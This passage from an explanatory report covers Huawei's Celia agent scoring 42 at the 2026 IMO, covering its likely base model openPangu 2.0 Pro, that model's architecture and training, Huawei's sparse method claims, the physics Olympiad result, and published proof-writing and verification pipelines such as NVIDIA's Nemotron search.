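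The argument depends on the size of the numbers, so some natural approaches cannot work. One such approach keeps only each number's set of prime factors, with the rule that any two sets must overlap. Evan Chen reports that some coordinators tried to prove a general statement about such sets that would have solved the problem, but the statement is false. A solution that never uses the order of the whole numbers therefore has a gap, even if every line looks plausible.

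Of the 42 students, 10 got 7 points, 14 got 1 and 17 got 0. The other student, Jayden Lee Pan of the team that the IMO ranks 28th, got 6. Nobody on the two teams that tied for 57th got more than 1 point on this problem or on Problem 3. At least 11 contestants solved this problem, counting the perfect scorer from another team.

Problem 5 of the 2024 contest produced a similar pattern. Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance (2025) in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, recalled that the problem's marking scheme listed items A to K, but only two, each worth a point, mattered for almost all papers. Most solutions got 0, 1 or 7.

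### Celia's solutions

There seems to be no public copy of Celia's six solutions. Celia scored 7 points on Problem 3, so the graders accepted both halves of its proof, and 7 on Problem 6, so it found a valid reason for the sequence to repeat. Evan Chen's notes contain or sketch more than one argument for the second half of Problem 3, and two for Problem 5, one of which uses calculus. Without Celia's text, readers can't tell whether it followed a standard route, or whether its proofs are short and readable or merely correct. NVIDIA has released all six of its submitted proofs, including its failed attempts at Problems 3 and 6, so readers can see where that system's arguments went wrong.

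## The model and the teams behind Celia

The language model inside Huawei's competition agent is unnamed. The obvious candidate is openPangu 2.0 Pro, which the company announced in June 2026 and released at the end of July, but only one website seems to connect it with the Olympiad result, and that site gives no source.

### The evidence for openPangu 2.0 Pro

*Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, on the news digest site Daily News, states that Celia's agent system "leverages the open-source openPangu 2.0 Pro model". The article is undated, looks machine-written and has an empty references section. Daily News' *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Exceeds Gold Medal Line in Physics Olympiad Exam* also links the model to Celia's physics result, but it is not independent support because it comes from the same site. The physics article also credits the model with twice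 the throughput per card of its mainstream rivals. Huawei made nearly the same claim at the model's launch, according to IT之家's *华为余承东发布开源盘古2.0模型，月底陆续开源7大组件* (2026), so the site may have combined news about Celia with publicity for Huawei's newest model.

More reliable sources do not name a model. Huawei's announcement, as published by 中华网, credits the "Celia Agent system". 钟 described a trend of pairing a general base model with a specialised agent, which implies that Celia had a base model, but did not identify it. 千龙网's long description of the physics system does not mention openPangu either.

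Huawei released the model's weights and a technical report on 31 July, ten days after it announced Celia's score. This was a good opportunity to connect the two, but neither 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026) nor the much longer 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026) mentions Celia or the Olympiad in covering the release. A company would normally want to advertise a perfect score, although Huawei's engineers may have finished the technical report before the contest.

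It would still be natural for Huawei to use its own model. Richard Yu (Yu Chengdong), who chairs Huawei's device business, presented openPangu 2.0 himself, and IT之家 reports that Huawei promoted it as well suited to agents and to HarmonyOS, the system Celia runs on. But the competition team could have used an unreleased model, several models together, or one published by another company. The physics system probably contained something besides openPangu 2.0 Pro, because it could read diagrams, and reports describe openPangu 2.0 Pro as a language model and do not mention image input. The six Olympiad problems were all in text, so they did not require image input.

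Celia plausibly uses openPangu 2.0 Pro, but the evidence does not establish that it does. The model's design shows what Huawei could build in mid-2026, even if this model did not write the six proofs.

### Could the released weights be the ones Huawei used?

Huawei published openPangu 2.0 in stages, and the larger model's weights came out after the contest:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Yu announces openPangu 2.0 Pro and a smaller model, Flash |
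| 30 June | Huawei releases Flash |
| 15 and 16 July | Students sit the Olympiad papers |
| 21 July | Huawei's announcement of Celia's score appears |
| 31 July | Huawei releases Pro's weights, basic inference code and technical report |
| 28 September | Huawei releases the training code |
| 16 November | A successor, openPangu 2.1 Pro, becomes available on Huawei Cloud |

These dates do not rule out that Celia used the released weights. A developer has a model's weights before releasing them, and Yu gave Pro's exact size a month before the contest, so the model probably existed in some form by then.

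But a model can change a lot without changing size. Huawei may have continued training Pro until late July, in which case an earlier version took part in the contest. The Celia team could also have trained a copy further on olympiad proofs and kept it private. 钟 reported that Huawei optimised the entry for competitions, which is consistent with either such a copy or an unchanged model with better instructions and tools.

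Anybody with enough hardware can now run the released weights on the six problems. A perfect score would show that these weights are good enough when used with a suitable agent, but not that Huawei used them in July. A poor score would not rule out that Huawei used them, because its agent might score much higher with the same weights.

The release has been fairly open. According to 李 (2026), in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源*, the September code covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and by the day the code came out people had downloaded Pro 8,834 times from AtomGit, a Chinese code-hosting site. The developer mrexodia distributes a converted copy of Flash, *openPangu 2.0 Flash GGUF*, under Huawei's own openPangu licence, and Pro probably has the same terms. "Open-weight" is therefore a safer description than "open source", which usually implies a standard licence.

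The 2.0 weights are the ones to use for testing the candidate from July. Huawei Cloud's newer model has upgrades for agents, coding and inference speed, according to 钛媒体's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro上线华为云*, and could give different results.

### Routing each token to a few experts

OpenPangu 2.0 Pro has 505 billion parameters, but because it is a mixture of experts, it uses only about 18 billion of them for any one token.

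A language model of this type is a stack of layers, and every token passes through all of them. In each layer, a part called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts. For each token:

1. A small network called the router computes a score for every expert.
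2. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores.
3. It adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and runs the two with the highest scores. After their weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the first expert contributes 62.5% of the result and the second 37.5%. The other two are not used for this token but may be used for the next. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because training determines what each expert handles, and the split need not follow subjects such as algebra and geometry.

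Pro uses 3.6% of its parameters per token, or one in 28. AI-Radar's *Huawei Launches openPangu 2.0* describes this as a record for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Huawei's previous large model used one in 18, or 39 billion of its 718 billion parameters, according to 昇腾社区's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025).

Each token takes roughly as much arithmetic as it would in an ordinary model with 18 billion parameters, so an agent working on a long proof can reason for longer or make more attempts with the same amount of computation. The computer still has to hold all 505 billion parameters in memory, because any expert may be needed next.

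The experts are spread across many chips, and if too many tokens go to experts on one chip, the other chips have to wait for it. To prevent this, Huawei's *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) divided the experts into equal groups and ran the same number from each group for every token, so that chips holding different groups had equal amounts of work. 智东西 mentions that openPangu 2.0 also has a load-balancing scheme, but does not explain how it works.

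### Keeping a long argument within reach

Pro has a context window of 512K tokens, which is the most text it can take into account at once. That limit covers the problem, the model's own reasoning and any earlier drafts the agent supplies.

When the network processes a new token, attention compares it with earlier tokens and draws most heavily on those that match best. The program keeps a key and a value for each earlier token in a cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The key is a list of numbers used in the comparison, and the value is a list of numbers containing the information that attention draws on. The cache grows with every token, and in a long proof attempt it can become too large for the available memory.

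OpenPangu 2.0 Pro reduces the cache with multi-head latent attention. A layer normally has many attention heads, each of which makes its own comparisons with its own keys and values. With 64 heads and 128 numbers in every key and value, the cache needs 16,384 numbers per token in each layer. Latent attention instead stores one shorter list, from which the network can reconstruct what all the heads need. If that list had 512 numbers, the cache would be 32 times smaller. (These sizes are only an example and not Huawei's.)

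For the smaller Flash model, mrexodia reports a cache of about 12 gigabytes at the full context of 524,288 tokens, or about 23 kilobytes per token for the whole network. A cache that size is small enough for a desktop machine with a lot of memory.

Compression saves memory, but comparing every new token with half a million others would still be slow. Huawei therefore used two sliding-window attention layers for every sparse one, according to 智东西.

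In a sliding-window layer, a token can use only a fixed number of tokens immediately before it, so the computation per token stops growing once the text is longer than the window. The window is enough for many routine steps in a proof, such as copying an expression from one line to the next.

A sparse layer can reach the whole text but uses only a small part of it at a time. A component called the indexer, which uses little compute, gives every earlier token a relevance score, and the layer then runs full attention on the highest-scoring tokens. Flash keeps the top 2,048 tokens, or one in 256 at full length. Pro may keep a different number.

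A long attempt at Problem 3 of the 2026 contest, the stick-cutting game, shows why a model needs both. Suppose the model scales the stick so that Liu's shortest segment has length 1, explores several arguments that fail, and returns to the scaling 200,000 tokens later. The sentence that set the scaling is now far outside a typical sliding window, but a sparse layer can still retrieve it. If the indexer gives that sentence too low a score, the layer leaves it out, and the model may continue as if the whole stick had length 1. The resulting proof could be wrong even though each line looks correct.

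mrexodia's tests of Flash suggest that the design works reasonably well at moderate lengths. The model found a single planted fact in texts of up to 100,000 tokens. On a small NVIDIA desktop computer it wrote about 25 tokens per second after a short text and 18.5 after one of 100,000 tokens, a loss of only about a quarter. Finding one planted fact is much easier than keeping a long argument consistent, though.

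Even half a million tokens may be far too few for a whole search. The 6 million tokens NVIDIA's system needed for Problem 1 would fill Pro's context about 11 times, and the 227 million for Problem 2 would fill it more than 400 times. If Celia needed anything similar, its agent must have split the work across many calls and chosen what to carry from one to the next.

### Writing several tokens at once

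A language model normally needs a full run of the network for every token it writes. Pro can save some of these runs with multi-token prediction, in which three small extra modules guess the three tokens after the next one. The main network checks all three guesses in one run, which takes little longer than an ordinary run because much of the time in a run goes to fetching weights from memory. The program keeps the guesses that come before the first one the main network rejects.

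For example, suppose the text so far is "Therefore n is divisible" and the guesses are "by", "3" and "and". The main network also produces "by" and "3", but then a full stop instead of "and". The program keeps the two correct guesses and adds the full stop, so a single run produces three tokens. If each guess has an 80% chance of being right when the earlier ones are right, a run produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 tokens on average, or nearly three.

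Under the usual checking rule, the main network determines the text, so multi-token prediction makes a proof attempt faster but not more likely to succeed. It helps most when each step depends on earlier ones, because the agent cannot divide those steps among parallel attempts. 智东西 reports that Pro's best time at a context length of 128K was 9.55 milliseconds per token on Huawei's hardware. At that speed, a single attempt would fill Pro's entire context in about 83 minutes, well within NVIDIA's 4.5-hour limit.

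### Training

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, used about 34 trillion tokens. 智东西 divides it into three phases. The first used 25 trillion tokens for general knowledge and language. The second used 8 trillion, almost a quarter of the total, for reasoning and advanced programming, the skills that matter most for an olympiad. The last 1.4 trillion included many long documents and records of agents at work, which Huawei kept whole to prepare the model for long tasks.

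Huawei also gave openPangu 2.0 Pro four parallel paths for carrying each token's representation from layer to layer, where ordinary models have one main path. Huawei adjusted the model's weights with a method called Muon, which, according to 智东西, let the model learn faster from the same amount of data.

Huawei trained the model on Ascend, its own family of AI processors. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) specifies the Ascend 910B and reports that Huawei used no NVIDIA chips for pretraining. 智东西 instead mentions clusters of CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that normally contains the later 910C, so the exact chip is less certain than the chip family.

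Open Source For You adds that Pro would be the first open-weight model of more than 500 billion parameters with this kind of pretraining. That is doubtful, because Huawei had already released its 718-billion-parameter model in October 2025, and 昇腾社区 describes it as trained on Ascend too. Earlier that year, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Tang, Yin et al., 2025) had described how to train a model of that size on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Yu said the 2026 model was smaller partly because Huawei was short of computing power, since it was supplying much of what it had to other Chinese companies. He also said Huawei cared more about speed than size.

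After pretraining came three stages of post-training:

1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. It combined quick answers and slow, step-by-step reasoning in one model, 凤凰网科技 reports.
2. Reinforcement learning of several specialist models in parallel. They covered logical reasoning, general questions, agent tasks and programming, each with its own data and its own way of scoring answers.
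3. On-policy distillation, which combined the specialists' skills in one model.

These specialists are complete models, unlike the experts inside a layer. Practice in one area can make a model worse in another, and training the specialists separately avoids this common problem. In the third stage, the combined model writes its own answers, and a specialist computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then moves the combined model's probabilities towards the specialist's. This corrects the mistakes the combined model actually makes, which copying finished answers would not do.

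The code that Huawei released in September gives some idea of the second stage. It lists mathematical reasoning as a typical use, with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. In GRPO, the model writes several solutions to one problem, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If one of four solutions is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces the right one.

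The training code handles mathematics in a single turn, with the model writing one solution without feedback along the way, while programming tasks can take several turns. This kind of training is easiest when a program can compare a final answer with the right one. Olympiad problems often ask only for a proof, as Problems 1, 2 and 6 did in 2026, so a team preparing for the contest would have needed a way to score whole proofs. The code does not show whether Huawei had one for Celia.

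### Benchmarks

The press coverage of the release contains little about mathematics. The text of 智东西's article describes openPangu 2.0's reasoning results as strong but gives no mathematics score. The technical report gives results only for Pro and Flash and does not compare them with other companies' models. It acknowledges one weakness, a clear gap with the best models in complex software engineering.

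Huawei's engineers also found that strong reasoning skills helped the model learn agent tasks, and that practicing agent tasks improved its multi-step reasoning. This would be useful for a competition agent, which has to do both. But a good benchmark score would not show that the model could write olympiad proofs, since many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer.

### The people and units involved

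Huawei's device cloud service, which publicised Celia's score, seems from its name to belong to the device business that Yu chairs. If so, Yu, who appeared before the audience at openPangu's launch, also oversees the team that announced the score. However, none of the reports on the Olympiad entry mentions him, and the team that announced the result may not have built the system.

The developers of Celia are the group most likely to have built the agent. After the physics contest, 千龙网 quoted the unnamed head of research and development of the "Huawei Celia team" as saying that the gold was "only a starting point". The person added that the aim of entering was to explore the limits of AI on difficult scientific problems, not to beat humans in an exam. These remarks concern physics, but Huawei entered both contests under the same name within weeks, so the same team probably produced both entries.

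The Pangu team developed the candidate model. Huawei publishes its work through a group called Ascend Tribe, which TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) credits with the September release. Many of the people behind earlier Pangu models are known by name. The reference list of *Pangu Pro MoE* gives 74 authors for the paper by Tang and colleagues. Some of them may also have worked on openPangu 2.0, but no public evidence shows that any worked on Celia's Olympiad entry.

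The Olympiad announcement names nobody from Huawei, whereas NVIDIA's paper lists its authors. Huawei has not said who designed Celia's agent, who prepared the model or how many people took part.

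## What Huawei says about how Celia solves problems

Huawei has described Celia's mathematical method in only one sentence, in its 21 July announcement as published by 中华网. The company believes it has made a breakthrough in four areas: modelling complex problems, reasoning over many steps, coordinating tools, and strict verification. ITBear repeated the list two days later without explaining it. Huawei does not seem to have published a technical report, talk or interview about the method since then, whereas NVIDIA released its full paper in September.

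钟's 22 July article for IT168 goes further, describing three cooperating components, for modelling, reasoning and tools, with a few details about each. 钟 names no source for these details, although the article credits Huawei for a separate claim about pilot projects. They may come from a briefing or be an informed guess at what Huawei's four phrases mean.

### Modelling the problem

The input here is the text of a problem. According to 钟, the output is a formal representation of the problem, written in exact notation that a program can work with.

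For Problem 2, the geometry problem, a program could place triangle ABC at fixed coordinates and give the unknown points K and L two coordinates each. The three angle conditions then become three equations in four unknowns, which generally leaves one degree of freedom. The claim that OM = ON becomes a fourth equation, to be derived from the first three.

A small translation error can lead a system to write a flawless proof of the wrong answer. In Problem 3, the stick-cutting game, Liu makes his marks before Xiang does. Suppose each may make one mark and a faulty translation lets Xiang go first. Xiang's best choice is the middle, and Liu then marks the middle of one half. Liu claims the piece of length 1/2, Xiang takes one of the 1/4 pieces, and Liu gets the other. Liu's total is 3/4, but the correct answer is 2/3.

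Huawei has not said what notation Celia translates problems into, whether it translates every problem, or how it checks a translation against the original text. Since all six solutions were correct, Celia either translated the problems accurately or recovered from any mistakes.

### Reasoning over many steps

This stage presumably starts from the modelled problem and produces a chain of deductions that can become a proof. 钟 adds that Celia can verify intermediate results by backtracking. The Chinese phrase could mean either that the system rechecks earlier results or that it returns to an earlier point when a result fails. A system would probably do both, since finding an error helps little if the system can't fix it.

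Problem 1, with the numbers on a blackboard, provides a small example. To show that the moves must end, a solver might first claim that every move reduces the number of prime factors on the board. A test on 4 and 9 refutes this, because the move turns them into 1 and 36 and the total stays at four prime factors. The solver can keep much of its earlier work by going back to the point where it chose what to count and also counting the entries greater than 1.

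Checking early saves effort because a false claim found only at the end may invalidate two pages of work. Huawei has not said how often Celia checks its work, what makes it backtrack or how many attempts it made at each problem.

A later article, 网易's *满分拿下IMO金牌！小艺Claw将“金牌解题力”落地日常使用场景* (2026), describes Celia as a group of agents and compares them to a mathematical research team whose members propose conjectures in parallel, explore different routes, check one another's work and correct their own. This fits 钟's description, since each agent could backtrack along its own route. On Problem 6, one agent might try the approach that keeps only each number's set of prime factors, which cannot work, while another looks at the size of the terms and finds the proof.

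The article, published on 6 August, appears to be the most recent account of the method, but it is promotional and gives no source for the description. It also leaves out how many agents there were and whether they all used the same language model.

### Using tools

A tool takes an exact request from the language model and returns a result the model can use in its next step. 钟 mentions tools for symbolic computation and for drawing geometry figures.

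Symbolic computation means working with formulas exactly, without rounding. To check the solutions f(x) = x + c in Problem 5, for instance, one needs the fact that the quadratic mean of two positive numbers x and z is at least their ordinary average. If a program receives the difference of the squares,

(x² + z²)/2 − ((x + z)/2)²,

it can simplify this to (x − z)²/4, which is never negative. A language model can do this algebra too, but over a long calculation it may drop a sign or a factor of 2.

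A drawing program takes the description of a figure and returns a picture or a set of coordinates. In an accurate figure for Problem 2 with the right extra points, the circle through A, K and L would appear to pass through E and F as well. Proving that it does is the longest step in the published proof. The figure does not prove this, but it gives the solver a specific claim to try to prove. Celia would need image input to look at a picture, but a text-only language model could use the coordinates.

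Huawei has not named any programs. It has also not said whether any of Celia's tools had internet access, or whether Celia could write and run its own code, which would have let it compute thousands of terms of the sequence in Problem 6.

### Strict verification

A verifier takes a candidate solution and returns a verdict, perhaps with a list of errors. Huawei presents strict verification as a separate capability, but 钟 mentions checking only as part of the reasoning engine.

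"Strict" could describe very different methods. A program could test OM = ON on a thousand random triangles, which would expose a false claim but not a missing step in a proof. Another language model could check the proof for gaps, but it might miss the same ones as the model that wrote it. Moshkov and colleagues concluded that such a "shared blind spot" probably explained why two model-based checks overrated NVIDIA's entry. Lean would check every step, but only in a formal version of the proof.

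Celia's score is not enough to judge how good its verification was. If most of its first drafts were correct, a weak verifier would have been enough. If it produced hundreds of drafts for each problem and only a few were correct, it needed a very good verifier to pick a correct one.

### A formal representation and a proof in prose

钟 refers to a formal representation of the problem, not of the proof, so the phrase doesn't imply that Celia proved the theorems in Lean. The equations for Problem 2 would count as a formal representation, and a system could calculate with them while writing its proof in ordinary prose from the start.

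A system could also find a complete proof in Lean and translate it into prose for the graders. But a single line of Lean can call an automatic procedure that proves an inequality, and a grader may want to see the steps. The system would have to reconstruct them, and could introduce an error that was not in the Lean version.

Magenta, the system built by Leang and colleagues, produces proofs in both prose and Lean. For the 2026 problems, they added a final judge that compares the original problem and the prose solution with the Lean statement and proof. If the prose contains an argument that is missing from the Lean version, the judge returns the solution as incomplete, even if the Lean code passes its own check. Suppose the prose solution to Problem 4 shows both that Mulan wins for the listed angles and that she cannot win for any others, but the Lean proof covers only the first part. Lean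 would accept that proof, but the judge should return the solution as incomplete because the second part has no formal proof.

Neither Huawei's announcement nor 钟's article mentions Lean. 钟 cites unnamed industry figures who see uses for the technology in theorem proving and chip verification, where formal proofs are common, but these possible applications do not show what Celia used in the contest. If Celia had checked its proofs in Lean, Huawei would have had good reason to advertise it, because it would strongly support the phrase "strict verification". The omission makes Lean somewhat less likely, but it is weak evidence because Huawei has published so little.

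### The physics Olympiad

Huawei has said more about how Celia handled the theory paper of the 2026 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO). Celia's score of 28.6 out of 30, which 千龙网 reported on 30 July, was above the gold line for theory.

The physics result came out nine days after the mathematics result, but the physics contest took place first. It ran from 4 to 12 July in Bucaramanga, Colombia, according to *High schoolers compete in European and International Physics Olympiads* (Simmons, 2026), and ended three days before the first mathematics paper. Huawei has not said when Celia took the physics paper, so the physics system may not be an improved successor to the mathematics system, even though its result was announced later.

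The paper had three long problems:

- The first involved the balance of torques in a fluid at rest, and relativistic scattering.
- The second was about repeated reflections of light, and included deriving a curve with the help of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a polynomial.
- The third dealt with a magnetic refrigerator. It asked for a proof of a Maxwell relation, an equation linking different thermodynamic quantities, and for an integral that gives the cooling time.

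Huawei has not said where Celia lost its 1.4 points. Two Vietnamese contestants did better, scoring the full 30 on the theory paper, according to VNU's *Viet Nam records best-ever result at International Physics Olympiad 2026* (2026). Students at the IPhO also have to solve experimental problems, but 千龙网 gives only a theory score for Celia, so the AI's "gold" covers only part of the competition.

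In a statement from the IPhO secretariat, the contest's co-presidents and secretary-general called Celia's performance "a historic milestone" and said that generative AI models had for the first time "successfully participated in the theoretical competition process". In the quoted text, they endorse the gold-medal level but do not mention the score of 28.6. 千龙网 reports that Celia was subject to the official marking standards, but it is slightly unclear whether the contest's own graders marked its answers.

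The secretariat's "first" refers to taking part in the contest, since AI systems had already solved such problems outside it. Huang (2026) reported in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* that a simple agent using Google's Gemini model had scored full marks five times on the previous year's theory exam. Those problems had been public for months, so Gemini could have seen them or their solutions during training. Celia's exam was new, which makes its result more informative if it took the exam before solutions were available.

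千龙网 attributes Celia's physics score to three techniques. Celia reads diagrams and turns their geometry and physical constraints into conditions it can calculate with. It checks each step of a derivation and goes back to correct contradictions. It also uses symbolic computation for exact algebra. 千龙网 says this guarantees "zero error", which is too strong, because exact algebra gives a wrong answer if the starting equation is wrong.

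### How much of this applies to the mathematics entry?

Diagram reading probably played little part in the mathematics result, because the six problems were in text. *HiPhO*, a benchmark that Yu, Wan and colleagues built from recent contests, notes that physics olympiad problems often come with complex diagrams. Yet 网易 lists interpreting diagrams among the skills that both contests demand. The article may have applied Huawei's description of the physics system to mathematics too, which is a reason to be careful with its account of the research team of agents.

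Step-by-step checking is a better match, since it fits Huawei's "strict verification" and is close to the backtracking that 钟 had described eight days before the physics report. But physics allows some checks that olympiad proofs don't. If a formula for the cooling time of a refrigerator comes out in units of energy, it is wrong, and a program can detect that without following the derivation. In Problem 6, the sequence repeats its pattern in every example anyone tries, so testing the conclusion can't show whether a proof has a gap. A verifier that works well in physics could therefore be much weaker on olympiad proofs.

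Symbolic computation appears in both accounts, but it was probably more useful in physics, where much of the work is long calculation. In the mathematics contest, it could have helped with Problem 5 and with a coordinate solution to Problem 2. Simplifying formulas does not help much with Problems 3, 4 and 6, where the main difficulty is finding a strategy or the right idea.

Huawei may have used the same general design for both contests, with different tools and instructions. That would fit the overlap between the descriptions, but the account of the mathematics system is missing, and the physics account is not a reliable substitute for it.

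### From the contest to the Celia app

Some version of the technology has reached users. On 22 July, 钟 reported that Huawei said parts of the competition agent were already being piloted in education and scientific computing. On 30 July, 千龙网 said users could expect later versions of the Celia app to derive formulas, check theories and analyse complex charts. By 6 August, according to 网易, version 11.6.6.310 of the app had a button labelled "IMO gold-medal problem solving" (IMO金牌解题).

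The button is in Celia Claw, a part of the app that breaks a task into steps and calls tools to complete them. Users can ask it to solve past IMO problems and can then study its reasoning. The underlying skill, "Celia competition problem solving" (小艺竞赛解题), also works on other questions. In 网易's main example, a teacher photographs a geometry problem and asks Celia Claw to guide a student towards the proof as a private tutor would. 网易 also recommends the skill to parents who help with homework and to researchers who need help with calculations.

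It is unclear how closely this feature resembles the system that scored 42. 网易 describes the contest ability as "deeply integrated" into Celia Claw but doesn't say whether the app runs the same agent with the same model. The contest allowed hours of computation. Few phone users would wait that long, and Huawei would probably not want to pay for that much computation on every request. The app may run a much shorter search, and it could show stored solutions to well-known problems. 网易 gives no score for the app's version.

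The article also claims that the same problem-solving ability carries over to programming, slides and video. Its example is Celia Claw turning a web article into a podcast, which requires summarising text and generating speech. Neither has much to do with proving theorems, so the example does not support the claim.

Anyone with the app can now test the feature, but the 2026 problems are a poor test because full solutions have been online since July. New problems of similar difficulty would be better. Users who try the 2026 problems may get readable proofs, but not necessarily the ones Celia submitted to the IMO's graders.

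## How proofs in ordinary language are generated and checked

Huawei has not published the procedure Celia used to write its proofs. Several other teams have published theirs, and these have the same basic steps. The agent:

1. writes many candidate proofs of the same problem
2. has verifiers look for errors in each candidate and score it
3. revises the most promising candidates, using the verifiers' criticisms
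4. repeats the checking and revising until a proof passes a strict test or time runs out
5. chooses one proof to submit.

Celia may have worked this way too, but the details of these systems are not evidence that it did.

A draft for Problem 1, which concerns numbers on a blackboard, might show that the moves must end with at most one number greater than 1 but not rule out a board full of 1s. A verifier can point out the gap, and one more sentence fills it. Fixing individual lines doesn't save a draft built on a wrong idea. The agent then needs a candidate that starts from a different idea, which is why it writes many at the outset.

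### A pipeline made of prompts

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, achieved strong results without training a model. They wrote one prompt for a solver and one for a verifier, and tried them on three commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In each run, the same model was both solver and verifier.

They instructed the solver to put rigour ahead of the final answer, and to present a partial result honestly if it could not finish. The first drafts were still mostly poor, partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning in a single call and almost always used them all. The program therefore sent each draft back to the model for improvement, which gave it a second allowance of tokens.

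The verifier then went through the proof step by step and wrote a "bug report" with two kinds of entry. A critical error breaks the logic, for example by subtracting one inequality from another (5 > 4 and 10 > 1, but 5 − 10 is not greater than 4 − 1). A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument. After a critical error, the verifier skipped everything that depended on it. At a gap, it assumed the step was true and continued, so that one report could cover the rest of the proof.

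Verifiers also report errors that do not exist. In an optional step, the model reviewed the report and deleted any mistaken findings before revising the proof. The program accepted a proof only if it passed the verifier five times out of five.

With each of the three models, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. Huang and Yang put this at about 85.7%, or 36 points out of 42. In a separate test by the evaluation project MathArena, each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and selected the one it rated best, scoring between 21.4% and 38.1%. The 85.7% is not an official score, since Huang and Yang offer the proofs themselves as evidence, not marks from IMO graders. MathArena's later test of the pipeline is more convincing. It ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students held after the code's release. The pipeline scored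 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

All three models failed on Problem 6 of 2025, which was about covering a grid with tiles. Gemini found an easy upper bound of 4048 for the number of tiles and tried to prove that no smaller number was possible. Its argument relied on the assumption that every tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can extend across both regions.

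### What repeated checks can achieve

An invented example shows why a program might require a proof to pass five times. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 candidate proofs and 2% of them, or 20, are right. A verifier passes 90% of the right proofs and 20% of the wrong ones. After a single check, 18 right proofs and 196 wrong ones remain, so a proof that has passed is only about 8% likely to be right. The verifier is fairly accurate, but it checks so many wrong proofs that the ones it passes by mistake outnumber the right ones.

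If the agent runs five independent checks and keeps only the proofs that pass all of them, the chance that an accepted proof is right is

(0.02 × 0.9⁵) / (0.02 × 0.9⁵ + 0.98 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 97%.

The drawback is that eight of the 20 correct proofs fail at least one check. This is acceptable if the agent has other correct candidates or time to revise.

The checks may not be independent, however. A wrong proof may contain a false step that looks plausible to the verifier every time. Suppose 5% of the wrong proofs, or 49, always pass, and the others still pass each check 20% of the time. The table, which is only illustrative, compares the results:

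| Checks a proof must pass | Right proofs left | Wrong proofs left | Chance that an accepted proof is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 196 | 8% |
| Five, all independent | 11.8 | 0.3 | 97% |
| Five, but 49 wrong proofs always pass | 11.8 | 49.3 | 19% |
| Sixteen, but 49 wrong proofs always pass | 3.7 | 49.0 | 7% |

When a verifier has a blind spot of this kind, extra checks eventually do harm, because they continue to reject some correct proofs by chance but never reject the 49 wrong ones. A better solution is a verifier with different weaknesses, which is roughly what NVIDIA tried to build.

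### Training Nemotron to write and check proofs

NVIDIA's official 2026 entry scored 30 points using three versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math RL*, NVIDIA's documentation for one of the versions, describes the model as a mixture of experts with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. That is about three times as many active parameters as openPangu 2.0 Pro has.

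One version was the general model, unchanged. NVIDIA made the other two from it, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning.

For the fine-tuned model, Moshkov and colleagues started with 15,879 difficult proof problems. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, write several proofs of each and revise the unsuccessful ones up to three times. They also collected examples of a model checking a proof, and of a model checking whether another verifier's complaints were fair. After filtering, they had 414,890 examples:

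| Type of example | Number |
|---|---|
| Writing a proof | 58,543 |
| Revising a proof | 67,971 |
| Checking a proof | 236,360 |
| Checking a verifier's judgment | 52,016 |

More than half of the examples were therefore about finding errors in a finished proof. Most attempts at hard problems fail, so the team kept only a sample of the checks that gave a score of 0. Otherwise, most of the proofs given to the model would have been bad.

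For reinforcement learning, the team chose 9,597 problems that the general model had solved in one, two or three out of four attempts. If all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, they get the same score, so comparing them provides no training signal. The model wrote 16 proofs per problem, and NVIDIA set aside part of the hardware for judging them. A training run used 1,088 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips in total.

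### The search

In the first round, the system wrote 384 proofs of each problem. Each of the three models made 16 attempts with each of eight prompts. One prompt asked first for the key lemmas, which are smaller statements that help to prove the main one. Another asked the model to compare several approaches, and another to look for counterexamples. The team wanted the attempts to differ so that they would not all fail for the same reason.

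Using several models had a similar purpose, and it worked well in NVIDIA's tests on 30 other olympiad problems, in which three language models from other companies graded the proofs. With 128 attempts per problem from the reinforcement-learning model, the top-ranked proofs earned 135 of 210 points. Another 128 attempts from the same model raised the total only to 139. Replacing those extra attempts with 64 from the fine-tuned model used slightly fewer tokens and raised the total to 159, because the fine-tuned model could solve problems that the other could not.

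Each of the two specially trained models then checked every proof eight times, without a reference solution. They gave 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a generally correct one with small errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 scores were 1.

If the system accepted no proof, it took up to 16 of the best proofs found so far and attached up to eight criticisms to each. Each of the three models then wrote four revisions of every proof, for up to 192 new candidates, which went through the same checks. The search could continue for up to eight rounds. On the 30 test problems, the system accepted proofs of 13 problems in the first round and of ten more in the second, after revision.

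A filter that used less computation would have lost much of this benefit. Moshkov and colleagues tested one that used three quick judgments of each first draft to select the best 32. In 44% of the problems they examined, it discarded the draft that had later developed into an accepted proof. A draft can look bad because of poor execution even when its idea is right.

### How strict should the panel be?

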